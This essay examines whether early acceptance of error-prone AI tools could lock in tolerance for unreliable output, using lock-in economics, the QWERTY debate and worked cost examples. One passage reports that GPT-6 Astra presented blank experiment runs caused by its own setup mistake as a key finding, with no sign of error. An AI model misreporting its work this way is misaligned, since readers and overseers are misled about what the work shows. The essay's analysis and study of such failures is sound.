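# Can early deployment norms lock in tolerance for unreliable AI behaviour?

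## What it would mean for tolerance of AI errors to be locked in

Companies began selling chatbots, coding assistants and other products that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it) while those products still made frequent mistakes. People used them anyway and found ways to live with the mistakes. The worry is that users, employers, courts and legislators who have grown used to unreliable AI may find it harder to insist on reliable AI later, even when somebody can build it.

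In an imaginary office, twelve people write planning reports for local councils. They start drafting them with an AI tool, which saves about two working days a report. Roughly one in twenty of the books and articles the tool cites does not exist. These made-up references are *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. After an awkward phone call from a client, the office manager has a junior colleague look up every reference and replace the false ones before a report goes out. The check takes an hour and a half, and nobody minds it much.

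*Reliability* is how consistently a system gives correct results in the use people put it to. In that office, the tool's reliability for references is about 95 percent, regardless of how well it writes or the hardest task it can sometimes do. *Tolerance* is the error rate that users, buyers, courts or regulators accept without refusing the product or penalising its maker. The office accepts almost no false references in the reports it sends out, but it accepts one in twenty in the drafts it gets from the tool. It can do this because it checks the drafts. That check is a *workaround*, a routine that lets people use a faulty product without anyone repairing the fault. The vendor can hardly see the workaround, because the office renews its subscription and files no complaint, so the sales figures look the same as they would if the tool invented no references.

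A *deployment norm* is a shared practice about how companies release a product and how people use it. One would exist if most vendors shipped their tools with small print telling users to verify the output, and most offices responded by giving someone the job of verifying it.

Two years later, the office has templates that fit the tool, a junior whose job description includes the check, and a fee schedule that allows for it. All the offices in the same position make up the *installed base*, which is the products, users and habits already in place when someone proposes a change. Now a rival vendor offers a tool that invents no references. To switch, the office would have to rebuild its templates, retrain twelve people and put up with some slow weeks. This is its *switching cost*, which is what a person or organisation must spend or give up to leave an existing arrangement.

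A process is *path dependent* when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present advantages and disadvantages. The term is most useful for cases where an early choice makes the same choice more likely later. As more offices use a tool, for example, more job applicants already know it and more councils expect its format, which gives the next office a further reason to pick it. Economists call this *increasing returns* and have built formal models of where it leads. People often use *path dependence* more loosely to mean that history matters, which is true of nearly everything and so explains little.

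*Lock-in* is the strong case, in which an arrangement persists because past adoption has made it hard to leave, even though a different one would have been better if adopted first. If the office keeps its error-prone tool out of inertia but would have been no better off starting with the rival, it is not locked in.

Locked-in tolerance would tie a whole market to a level of error, whereas ordinary lock-in ties a customer to a product. Products could still compete heavily with each other. The office could change vendors every year and still keep the small print and the junior with the checklist, because every vendor sells on the same terms.

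### Where tolerance can settle

Tolerance of AI errors can become established in users' expectations, work routines and rules. Some of these are harder to change than others, and changing one does not necessarily change the rest.

Tolerance can be an expectation that individuals hold. A junior employee stops being surprised when an AI tool invents a journal article and starts to think of it as something these tools do. No one has to approve a change of mind, so a month with a better tool might be enough to reset the expectation. But a person who believes that all such tools invent references has little reason to look for one that does not.

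Routines are built into budgets and work schedules, as the hour and a half is built into the fee quote and somebody's working week. They can also decay without anyone deciding that they should. After forty clean reports, the junior begins to skim. This is close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat a known departure from a safety rule as normal because it has repeatedly caused no disaster.

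Rules include contracts, professional codes, court decisions and statutes. If the council's standard contract makes the consultant answerable for any text that an AI tool drafted, it places no responsibility on the tool's maker, and that remains so until somebody amends the contract. In negligence cases, courts often judge the *standard of care*, the level of caution the law requires, partly by what others in the trade do. A habit that spreads widely enough can therefore help set the standard by which a court later judges it.

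### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Why does the office still put up with invented references after two years? Three answers fit everything described so far.

The product may be immature, with its makers still working on the fault. In that case, the office is tolerating the errors only until they are fixed, and it will drop the check once the check stops catching any.

Accepting the errors may instead be the cheapest sensible choice. The tool saves two days and checking its work takes an hour and a half, so the office would be foolish to give it up even if it never improved. If the flawless rival cost more per report than an hour and a half of a junior's time, the office would be right to keep buying the flawed one. This explanation doesn't depend on the office's history, since an office that opened tomorrow would make the same choice.

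Alternatively, early adoption itself may have made a higher standard harder to impose. In that case, a new office with no templates or habits would buy the reliable tool at the same price, while the old office kept its unreliable one. In a worse version, the new office cannot buy the reliable tool because no vendor has built it, and no vendor has built it because thousands of offices already pay their own staff to correct the errors of the unreliable kind. People in that position never see the better arrangement, which makes the problem hard to detect as well as to fix.

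The right response depends on why people tolerate the errors. If the technology is still immature, it makes sense to wait. If accepting errors is the cheapest choice, there may be nothing to correct, unless the people who suffer the errors are different from the people who save the money. A resident who loses a planning objection because of a false reference, for example, never agreed to that trade-off. Only lock-in gives a special reason to act early, because each new adopter makes it harder to change course. A hospital and a marketing agency may tolerate the same error rate for different reasons, and an arrangement that began as the cheapest choice can become locked in if a better one appears and nobody switches to it.

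### How capable and how reliable AI is in late 2026

The leading models can now do work that very few people can. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the model and its restricted-access twin solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, turning it into a form that a computer can check. These results show what the models are capable of, not how often they get ordinary work right. Two other sets of results come close to measuring that.

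The Remote Labor Index is a test made up of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

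When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8 percent by the middle of 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes that figure from Anthropic's own comparisons and warns against reading it as a share of the world's jobs, since the index covers a selected set of remote projects. The rise over thirteen months is startling, but the model still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

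Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a stricter test by judging whether the work would be acceptable from one of its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met that standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short of this standard.

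An earlier round in October shows roughly how far short the models fall. It used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of items it meets on the checklist Epoch would use for a human employee, and a task is fit to hand over at 100 percent. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failed task, because a person must still find and fix each mistake. Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models, and a reader who skimmed the write-up would have believed the false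 finding without seeing any sign of a mistake.

A fault of that sort takes a lot of work to check for, and handing the check to another AI does not yet solve the problem. The Remote Labor Index team built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9 percent of projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25 percent. One GPT-5.5 submission for an architecture job included a polished picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and software agents are still poor at operating such programs. The office's invented references are easier to catch, because a checker only has to find out whether each reference exists.

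Invented answers have become much rarer in the best products. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, asked models questions whose answers were not in the documents provided, and counted how often they made something up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 10.3 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 7.6 percent, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 0.7 percent. This is one firm's test on its own materials, and it measures only one kind of error. Still, the drop between the two Claude models, from about one in 13 to about one in 140, is large enough to change the purpose of a checking step.

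### Why fast improvement cuts both ways

If the imaginary office gets a tool that improves at that pace, the flaw may disappear before the habit becomes fixed. Two years is a short time for a work routine, and a junior who finds nothing wrong month after month will eventually ask to do something else. If most of the installed base is only a year or two old, there may be little keeping it in place.

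People may also keep tolerating errors after the AI becomes more reliable. The vendor loses nothing by keeping the small print about verifying everything, which leaves users responsible for the remaining errors long after the vendor could have accepted that responsibility itself. For example, a contract clause written when one reference in twenty was false still applies when only one in a thousand is. By then the vendor could perhaps offer a guarantee, but its customers no longer think to ask for one.

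Frontier improvements also reach everyday users late. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is meant for unusually hard work and that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the default for most tasks. In the comparison Hinchcliffe cites, Opus 5.5 scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score. Mowshowitz finds little difference between the two for everyday purposes and notes that some benchmark scores barely differ. People form habits around the errors of the models they use, and those models can score well below the headline results.

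### The worry and the reply

The writer Vincent Carchidi argues in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed* that "industry has lowered its standards for the deployment of AI models". The standard he means is a *performance guarantee*, which he defines as enough reliability to deploy a system for its advertised purpose without regular human oversight. He says such guarantees were once customary in computer science, and that developers would have kept a model that hallucinated in the laboratory until they had dealt with the problem. As an example, he cites a set of block-stacking puzzles on which Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, scored perfectly, while OpenAI's o1-preview did worse as the puzzles grew. He anticipates the objection that Fast Downward is a narrow planner and o1-preview a general-purpose system, and replies that this excuse already depends on the lowered standard.

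That reply is too quick, because no office can draft a planning report with Fast Downward. Most buyers had to choose between an unreliable general tool and no general tool, so Carchidi's example does not rule out the cheapest-choice explanation. He also does not claim that the lower standard is locked in. He urges the industry to return to its older standard and suspects that it will after some more hype, which implies that it still can. To establish lock-in, one would have to show that lowering the standard has itself made the older one harder to restore.

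For the view that glitches belong to an interim stage, the plainest statement comes from Hong, Burnham and Bye. They were explaining why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores, and had no quarrel with Carchidi in mind. As AI improves, Hong and colleagues write, "it will tip over the 100% threshold for more tasks", and people will then hand those tasks over. They have an example. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could already do it, and the group now partly automates that step. (The November result, in which no model passed anything, therefore comes from a set of tasks that had already lost one success.)

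The two sides disagree about whether the threshold for acceptable performance will stay fixed. Hong and colleagues picture models improving towards a fixed threshold, which is a fair description of Epoch, where the staff wrote the checklist and grade against it. Carchidi fears that the threshold will drop to match what models can do. Even the chart task shows a little of this, since Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try only "most of the time". That is probably fine for charts, because a bad one is easy to see and quick to redo. It is less clear that buyers would insist on 100 percent reliability for work like the botched pilot experiment, where the error looked like a finding.

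## Economic and game-theoretic models of lock-in

In the 1980s economists worked out how a market of sensible buyers can get stuck with the worse of two options. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled two new technologies competing to replace an old one. Later writers mostly cite the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model is a useful place to start because nobody in it is lazy or badly informed.

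### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur counts any way of getting a job done, including a pure method, as a technology. So technology A could be drafting with an error-prone AI tool and having a junior check the result, and technology B could be paying for a tool that makes fewer errors.

Offices arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or B on arrival. Half lean towards A and half towards B. An office's payoff from a technology is the value it places on that technology plus a bonus, r, for each earlier adopter. Suppose an A-leaning office values A at 10 and B at 8, and r is 0.1. If 30 offices have already chosen A and 51 have chosen B, the newcomer's payoff is 10 + 3 = 13 from A and 8 + 5.1 = 13.1 from B, so it chooses B even though it would otherwise prefer A.

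In general, an A-leaning office goes over to B when

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A),

which rearranges to a lead for B of more than 2 / 0.1 = 20. Once B is 21 ahead, both kinds of office choose it, every arrival adds to the lead, and nobody picks A again. If the B-leaning offices have the same preference gap in the other direction, A wins in the same way once it is 21 ahead.

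Each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, with equal probability, until it reaches one of the two limits. It always reaches one eventually, and with these numbers that takes 441 adopters on average. Early luck matters a lot, because a technology that is only seven adopters ahead has a two-in-three chance of taking the whole market, according to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a worked treatment of the mathematics.

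Small subsidies stop working after that. When B is 50 ahead, an A-leaning office would lose 3 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 2 would not change its choice, and the subsidy needed grows with every new adopter. The winner may also be the worse technology, since B could have won because many B-leaning offices happened to arrive in a row, even if A would have been better for everyone with the same number of adopters.

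These results depend on r. If r is zero, each office follows its own taste and the two technologies split the market. If r is 0.01, the decisive lead rises to more than 200 and the average wait to about 40,000 adopters. For checking AI drafts, r might be positive because job applicants already know the routine or clients expect it, but the model doesn't show how large these effects are. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of experience level off. Such levelling off seems quite likely here, because the thousandth office to look up references probably teaches the next one very little that the first hundred had not.

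Arthur also simplified by assuming that buyers cannot wait, do not look ahead, and face prices that no seller can adjust. He assumed too that the version each buyer gets never changes after purchase, whereas most people use AI models that providers update.

### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, whose early typewriter tended to jam when its typebars clashed. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs did not need the layout. One competitor offered a middle row, DHIATENSOR, whose ten letters can spell over 70 percent of English words.

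People then learned touch typing on Remington's QWERTY machines. David gives three reasons why this locked in the layout. First, a typewriter was worth more to an employer if trained typists could use it, and the skill was worth more to a typist if employers owned the machine. Second, the system got cheaper as its share grew. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

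This is lock-in in the strong sense only if a better alternative lost. David's candidate for that alternative was the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, and *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, brought the argument to a wider public. The 1990 paper criticises a 1944 Navy experiment in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 retrained on QWERTY gained only 28 percent. The Navy report measured the two groups differently. It used the first and last scores for the Dvorak typists, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz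 and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cite an office-machine expert's account that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

These flaws seriously undermine a study that much of the argument relies on. QWERTY did persist, but the flaws remove most of the reason to regret it.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), a newer reply, challenges the account of QWERTY's origin. It reports that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have struck neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore close to the best possible solution to jamming, and hardly an accident. This weakens David's argument less than it seems to, since he agreed that later machines had removed the jamming problem. Arthur thought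 that in the most common real case, people adopt something for good reasons, conditions change, and everything built around it stays in place. Checking AI drafts fits that description better than it fits adoption by chance. Checking made sense when one reference in twenty was false, and the worry is about what happens after that stops being true.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the dispute over QWERTY arises because people use one term for claims of very different strength. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates those claims.

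In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the *second degree*, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the *third degree*, people fail to take a better option that is known and achievable, either at the time of the choice or later. Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case of it.

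They expect few such cases because a known, fixable mistake is a business opportunity. In a numerical example they take from Arthur, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B gives everyone more once enough people use it. If buyers know this and expect enough others to choose B, they can choose it from the start. If only B's owner knows, the owner can subsidise the first customers and recover the money from later ones. If nobody knows, choosing A was not a mistake that anyone could have corrected. A vendor with a more reliable AI tool could likewise offer the first year free, or promise to compensate customers for any false reference.

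This argument is good where buyers can recognise the better product once they have it, but weaker where they can't, as in the pilot experiment at Epoch AI in which blank results became a key finding. A guarantee against false references is easy to enforce, but somebody would have to find plausible misreadings of data before a guarantee against them could be enforced.

The definition is also easy to stretch. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a change like any other cost, so if persuading everyone to move would cost more than the move would gain, staying put was efficient all along. Applied generously, that rule would count almost any surviving practice as efficient. The rule is still useful because it requires anyone alleging lock-in to name a remedy and its cost.

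### When does keeping the checkers become a mistake?

This example uses invented costs per 100 documents for the planning office from the previous section. Having staff check the drafts costs £1,200 to set up and £500 to run, and the errors they miss cost another £500. A more reliable model costs £1,000 extra and needs no checkers, but its remaining errors cost £1,000.

| Cost per 100 documents | Staff checking | More reliable model |
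|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 1,200 | 0 |
| Running cost or extra price | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that get through | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total for an office choosing fresh | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Total after the office has paid for set-up | 1,000 | 2,000 |

An office that opens today should buy the better model, but one that already has its checkers should keep them, because it cannot recover the 1,200 it has already spent. The two offices have the same work and face the same prices, so their choices differ only because of their histories.

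The established office is making no mistake by keeping its checkers, although this looks like lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis describe almost the same situation, in which a firm keeps inferior equipment because running it costs less than buying and running the new kind, and they class it as first-degree path dependence. If the better model came out only after the office had trained its checkers, the office may regret the timing, which makes the case second-degree. If the better model was already on sale and the manager knew both sets of costs, choosing the checkers was a third-degree error that wasted 200, though keeping them is still the right decision today.

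The result also depends on how long the set-up lasts. After the initial outlay of 1,200, checking saves 1,000 on every 100 documents, so it recovers the outlay after 120 documents. An office that expects to write more than that before it has to retrain anyone should choose checking even when starting fresh. If the set-up wears out after exactly 100 documents, because the junior leaves or the templates go out of date, the office switches away from checking, since saving another 1,000 would not cover a new outlay of 1,200.

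Lock-in outlasts the original staff only if the example includes Arthur's r. Suppose so many offices check AI drafts that new recruits arrive knowing how, and the set-up cost falls from 1,200 to 900. Checking now costs a new office 1,900 in total, compared with 2,000 for the better model, so new offices choose checking too. Each one adds to the supply of trained checkers.

Whether that is a real loss depends on what the other path would have looked like. Suppose that if 50 offices committed to the reliable model, its maker could cut the extra price from 1,000 to 300 and halve the cost of its errors to 500. Each office would then spend 800, less than the 1,000 that established offices now spend. But an office that switches alone pays 2,000, so none switches. Together the 50 offices lose 10,000 on every round of 100 documents each. If a trade association could organise a joint purchase for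 less than that, the loss is third-degree and someone should correct it. If organising it would cost more, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that no better arrangement is available.

An office that dismissed its checkers would save 500 even if the extra false references did 2,500 worth of damage to residents. A new office would have the same incentive to go without checkers, so path dependence does not explain the harm to residents.

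### Why rules may be stickier than products

The business opportunity that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is harder to find in politics, because nobody can buy an outdated liability rule, improve it and sell it at a profit. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies Arthur's idea of increasing returns to politics and argues that such processes are likely to be common there.

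The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists the four features that Pierson says cause positive feedback in politics: political results depend on collective action, institutions are densely packed, people with authority can use it to gain more power, and politics is complex and opaque.

Four things would help preserve a rule that makes the consultant answerable for whatever an AI tool drafted. Each small consultancy would gain only a little from changing the rule and would prefer to leave the lobbying to others. Insurers and professional bodies would have based their own terms on it. The tools' makers, whom the rule protects, would have more money to defend it as their sales grew. A resident harmed by a false reference would have trouble tracing the harm back to a clause about drafting. These are reasons to expect rules to outlast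 the conditions that produced them, but they don't establish that any particular rule on AI has done so, and political bargains do collapse, sometimes quickly.

### Delegating without checking

The models so far concern a choice between ways of controlling errors. The most direct application of Arthur's work to AI concerns people who stop controlling them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, ranges users from those who rebuild every argument for themselves to those who accept whatever comes out, and asks what happens when the second habit spreads. The benefit to one user of delegating without checks is

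U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n,

where n is the number of people who do it, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is Arthur's bonus for doing what others do. In Hila's account, quality may improve at first as more people join in. Past some level of adoption it falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge what they are reading.

To illustrate the trap with made-up numbers, suppose quality is 100 when 100 people delegate and 80 when 200 do, with C at 2 and r at 0.15. The first term falls from 50 to 40, but the second rises from 15 to 30, so each user's benefit goes up from 65 to 70 even though the work is a fifth worse. This happens only if the increase in the conformity bonus outweighs the loss of quality. If r were 0.05, the benefit would fall from 55 to 50, and some users would presumably start to reconsider.

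Hila's formula can't be used to predict how many users would leave or when, because a user making that decision would have to compare it with a matching formula for people who check, which Hila doesn't give. The model therefore doesn't yield a definite tipping point, unlike Arthur's (a lead of more than 20 in the example above). The condition attached to the formula also contains a small mathematical error, since it makes quality fall at every level of adoption, although the text allows quality to rise first.

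Hila also treats the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two consultancies compete for work from the same councils. If both check their drafts, each earns 3. If only one checks, the other undercuts it and earns 5, while the firm that checks earns 0. If neither checks, each earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by not checking (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both stop checking and earn 1 each, although both would earn 3 if they kept checking.

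That would be a bad outcome, but it isn't path dependent. In a single round of this game, the firms don't check, regardless of whether their industry has checked for fifty years or never has. Getting them to check requires changing the payoffs, for instance through audits or penalties, and the timing of that change makes little difference.

Hila describes a second game, in which history matters. Members of a small group choose whether to disclose their AI use and sources, and each does best by matching the others. A team in which everyone discloses stays that way, and so does a team in which nobody does, even though all members would be better off if everyone disclosed. An early habit can therefore decide which of the two outcomes a team gets, and members have to switch together to change it. Whether early norms are worth trying to influence depends heavily on whether AI checking in real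 offices resembles the first game or the second.

Hila's paper is purely theoretical. Nobody has yet shown that the quality of results falls as more people delegate, and it could as easily rise, since the tools are also improving. Hila also assumes the loss of judgement, at least at the scale the model needs, and the ranking of the payoffs. If clients catch false references and drop the firms responsible, the consultancy that stops checking may earn less than its careful rival, and the dilemma disappears. Hila does not treat lock-in as inevitable, since a stubborn minority of checkers might prevent it, or institutions might impose rules about sources and audits.

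### What a model update can undo

An office that subscribes to an AI tool can get a more reliable model without paying a switching cost. The vendor may replace the model over a weekend with one that invents far fewer references, while the screen looks the same and the office's templates still work. By contrast, a typist who bought a QWERTY machine in 1890 had that layout until the machine broke.

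This is the most serious objection to carrying Arthur's model over to AI errors. His buyers keep the version they bought, so being stuck with a product means being stuck with its faults. An update separates the two. In the worked example, suppose an update improves the office's existing tool so much that errors in unchecked drafts would cost only 400. The check costs 500 to run, so the office should drop it, and the 1,200 it once spent on set-up has no bearing on the decision. Dependence on one vendor could even help, since a repair would reach every customer at once. (So would a new fault, if the update introduced one.)

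An unwanted error survives in such a market only if something stops the vendor from repairing it or stops the repair from working. The most likely obstacle is money. The office spends 500 on checking and the vendor pays none of it, so the vendor gains from a repair only if customers would pay more for the repaired tool or leave if it weren't repaired. Hila argues that AI companies can do better by making their products seem trustworthy than by making the output easy to verify. This works only while customers can't tell the difference, which is hard to do once they have stopped checking. An office could also keep paying for a useless check, because if it never counts the errors its junior catches, it won't notice when the number reaches zero.

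Sometimes a repair removes something that customers like. A tool that leaves a gap where it has no reliable source is more accurate than one that fills the gap with an invention, but its report looks unfinished. If buyers compare the two in a quick trial, the vendor may have good reason not to fix the fault. Customers may also have built their own software around the old behaviour and ask to keep the old version, in which case the design is frozen, as in Arthur's model.

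Product updates also cannot change anything outside the product. David's typewriter makers could change their keys cheaply, but this made no difference because the typists' training was the expensive part of the system. An AI vendor can improve its model just as cheaply from the customer's point of view, but the consultant will still have to check everything under the client's contract. This suggests a narrower claim than the usual one about lock-in. Errors themselves should be fairly easy to remove wherever customers can see them and vendors can profit from removing them, but no such mechanism changes how responsibility for errors is divided. Telling these apart in practice requires observations that distinguish lock-in from ordinary acceptance.

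### Slow adoption where errors are expensive

Lock-in also needs a large installed base, which may be slow to build where errors do the most damage. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations change, and especially slowly in safety-critical work, where regulators and the organisations themselves want evidence before they rely on it. In Arthur's terms, n stays small for longer in a hospital than in a marketing agency, which leaves time for better models to arrive before habits and rules form around the worse ones.

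One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows the limits of this protection. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's internal validation. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat this as a reason for caution, but hospitals had still adopted the tool.

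The argument also works best where the organisation adopting the AI bears the consequences of its mistakes. A hospital that harms a patient can expect a lawsuit. The planning office has less reason to go slowly, since residents bear most of the harm from a missed false reference.

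## Observations that would separate lock-in from ordinary acceptance

Even a completely accurate history of how offices came to check AI drafts might not show lock-in. Suppose a historian records that vendors shipped their tools with warnings, that offices assigned someone to check the drafts, and that both practices were still in place five years later. The same events would have happened if checking had been the cheapest choice each year.

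Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, raised this problem for research on organisations. Under their strict definition, a process is path dependent only if the starting conditions did not determine the outcome, a chance event set the path, a self-reinforcing mechanism kept the process on it, and only an outside shock could end it. The author of a case history has to judge all of this afterwards, usually from facts that allow more than one reading. For AI, that would mean deciding whether vendors arrived at the small print about verifying output by chance or their lawyers planned it, and whether the practice is stuck or just slow to change. Vergne and Durand therefore recommended moving away from case histories towards simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies, which try to establish what would have happened if an early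 event had gone differently.

*Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe, 2010), a reply in the same journal issue, disputes that these methods are any more objective, because an experimenter also chooses the starting conditions, the time frame and the strength of the reinforcement. Two laboratory studies support this point. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran sixty rounds of competition between two platforms, and their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2012) replicated that result, then raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that players would not normally settle on. The result disappeared, even though the change made neither platform better or safer. An experiment on AI errors should therefore base its payoffs on those in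 real offices.

Garud and colleagues prefer to follow people as events unfold, using notes made at the time, because hindsight makes any outcome look inevitable. This is practical for AI, where many habits are still forming. Dobusch and Kapeller (2013), in *Breaking New Paths*, argue for combining methods, since how a path begins and what keeps people on it are different problems. Vergne and Durand seem right that case histories can't settle the matter alone, but researchers still have to find out what offices actually do before designing an experiment about them.

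Vergne and Durand's condition that a norm arise by chance matters less here, because a norm that vendors chose deliberately could trap people just as well. A test for AI can therefore ignore how the small print originated and focus on what keeps it in place.

### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same language models had come out under a stricter norm, with vendors paying for every false reference from the first day. Offices might have more reliable tools by now, or they might have no tools because vendors had stayed out of the market.

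Comparisons between countries or professions are weak evidence of lock-in. A profession that banned AI drafting early probably did so because mistakes do more harm there, and its members would accept fewer errors today even without the ban. Researchers can do better by varying the history of individual people and offices, but they can't vary the history of a whole market. If no vendor builds a reliable tool because thousands of offices already pay for checkers, old and new offices face the same poor choice, and comparing them won't reveal the lock-in. Evidence for lock-in therefore has to come from prices and contracts as well as from users.

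### People with different histories accept different error rates

If tolerance depends only on present costs, two offices that now have the same tool, work and prices should accept the same error rate, even if one started with a worse tool. If early experience has shaped tolerance, the office that started with the worse tool should accept a higher error rate.

*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2010) makes this kind of comparison for groceries, matching the purchases of 38,000 American households in 238 product categories to where the shoppers had lived. Someone who moves to another state finds the same brands, prices and advertising as the new neighbours, so any remaining difference in what they buy suggests that their past still influences them. About 60 percent of the gap between the old and new states' buying patterns closed as soon as people moved,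 but half of the rest took more than 20 years to close. If a brand had 80 percent of sales in the old state and 50 percent in the new one, its share of newcomers' purchases would drop immediately to 62 percent and still be above 56 percent two decades later.

A similar study could follow employees who leave a firm that checks AI drafts lightly for one that checks them strictly. Any change in how they check drafts during the first week reflects the new employer's rules, and any light checking that persists is probably habit. This habit may be weaker than grocery shopping habits, because missing a false reference can embarrass an employee and grocery choices carry no similar risk.

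Random assignment would provide stronger evidence. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) offers a usable design. The researchers varied the number of errors people saw and the difficulty of the tasks where they saw them, then measured AI use through participants' bids. They expected people who saw more errors to use the AI less, which is the opposite of growing used to errors. Both could happen if annoyance sets in within an hour and habit forms over months, so a test of lock-in would have to run for months. Half the volunteers would practise with a tool that invents one reference in 20, and half with one that invents one in 200. Everyone would then get the better tool, and the researchers would measure how many errors each group accepts.

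### Early and late adopters: a worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred planning consultancies bought an AI tool two years ago, when one in 20 of its references was false. Another hundred bought it last month, after an update had cut the rate to one in 200. Both groups now use the same model.

A researcher describes a rival tool that invents no references but costs £500 more a year, and asks each office how many false references per 100 its present tool would have to produce before the office switched. The average answer is 4 among early adopters and 2 among late adopters. Two years with a poor tool seem to have doubled the error rate that an office will accept.

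Now suppose that experience changes nobody. Some offices are relaxed and would always switch at 5, while others are careful and would always switch at 1. When the tool was poor, it appealed mostly to relaxed offices, so they make up 75 of the early adopters and only 25 of the late ones. The averages are

early: (75 × 5 + 25 × 1) / 100 = 4

late: (25 × 5 + 75 × 1) / 100 = 2,

exactly as before. The two explanations differ only in what the offices would have answered before they bought anything.

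| Average switching point (false references per 100) | If experience changes tolerance | If offices only select themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, before buying | 2 | 4 |
| Early adopters, now | 4 | 4 |
| Late adopters, before buying | 2 | 2 |
| Late adopters, now | 2 | 2 |

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls a real effect of experience on later behaviour *true state dependence* and the mere appearance of one *spurious state dependence*. He illustrates the difference with people drawing balls from urns. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, each red draw makes later ones more likely. If each person's urn instead has a different but fixed mix, past draws still predict later ones, but only because they reveal that mix. Researchers need repeated observations of the same people to tell the two apart. In Heckman's data on married women's employment,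 past work did affect later work for women past their childbearing years, but methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

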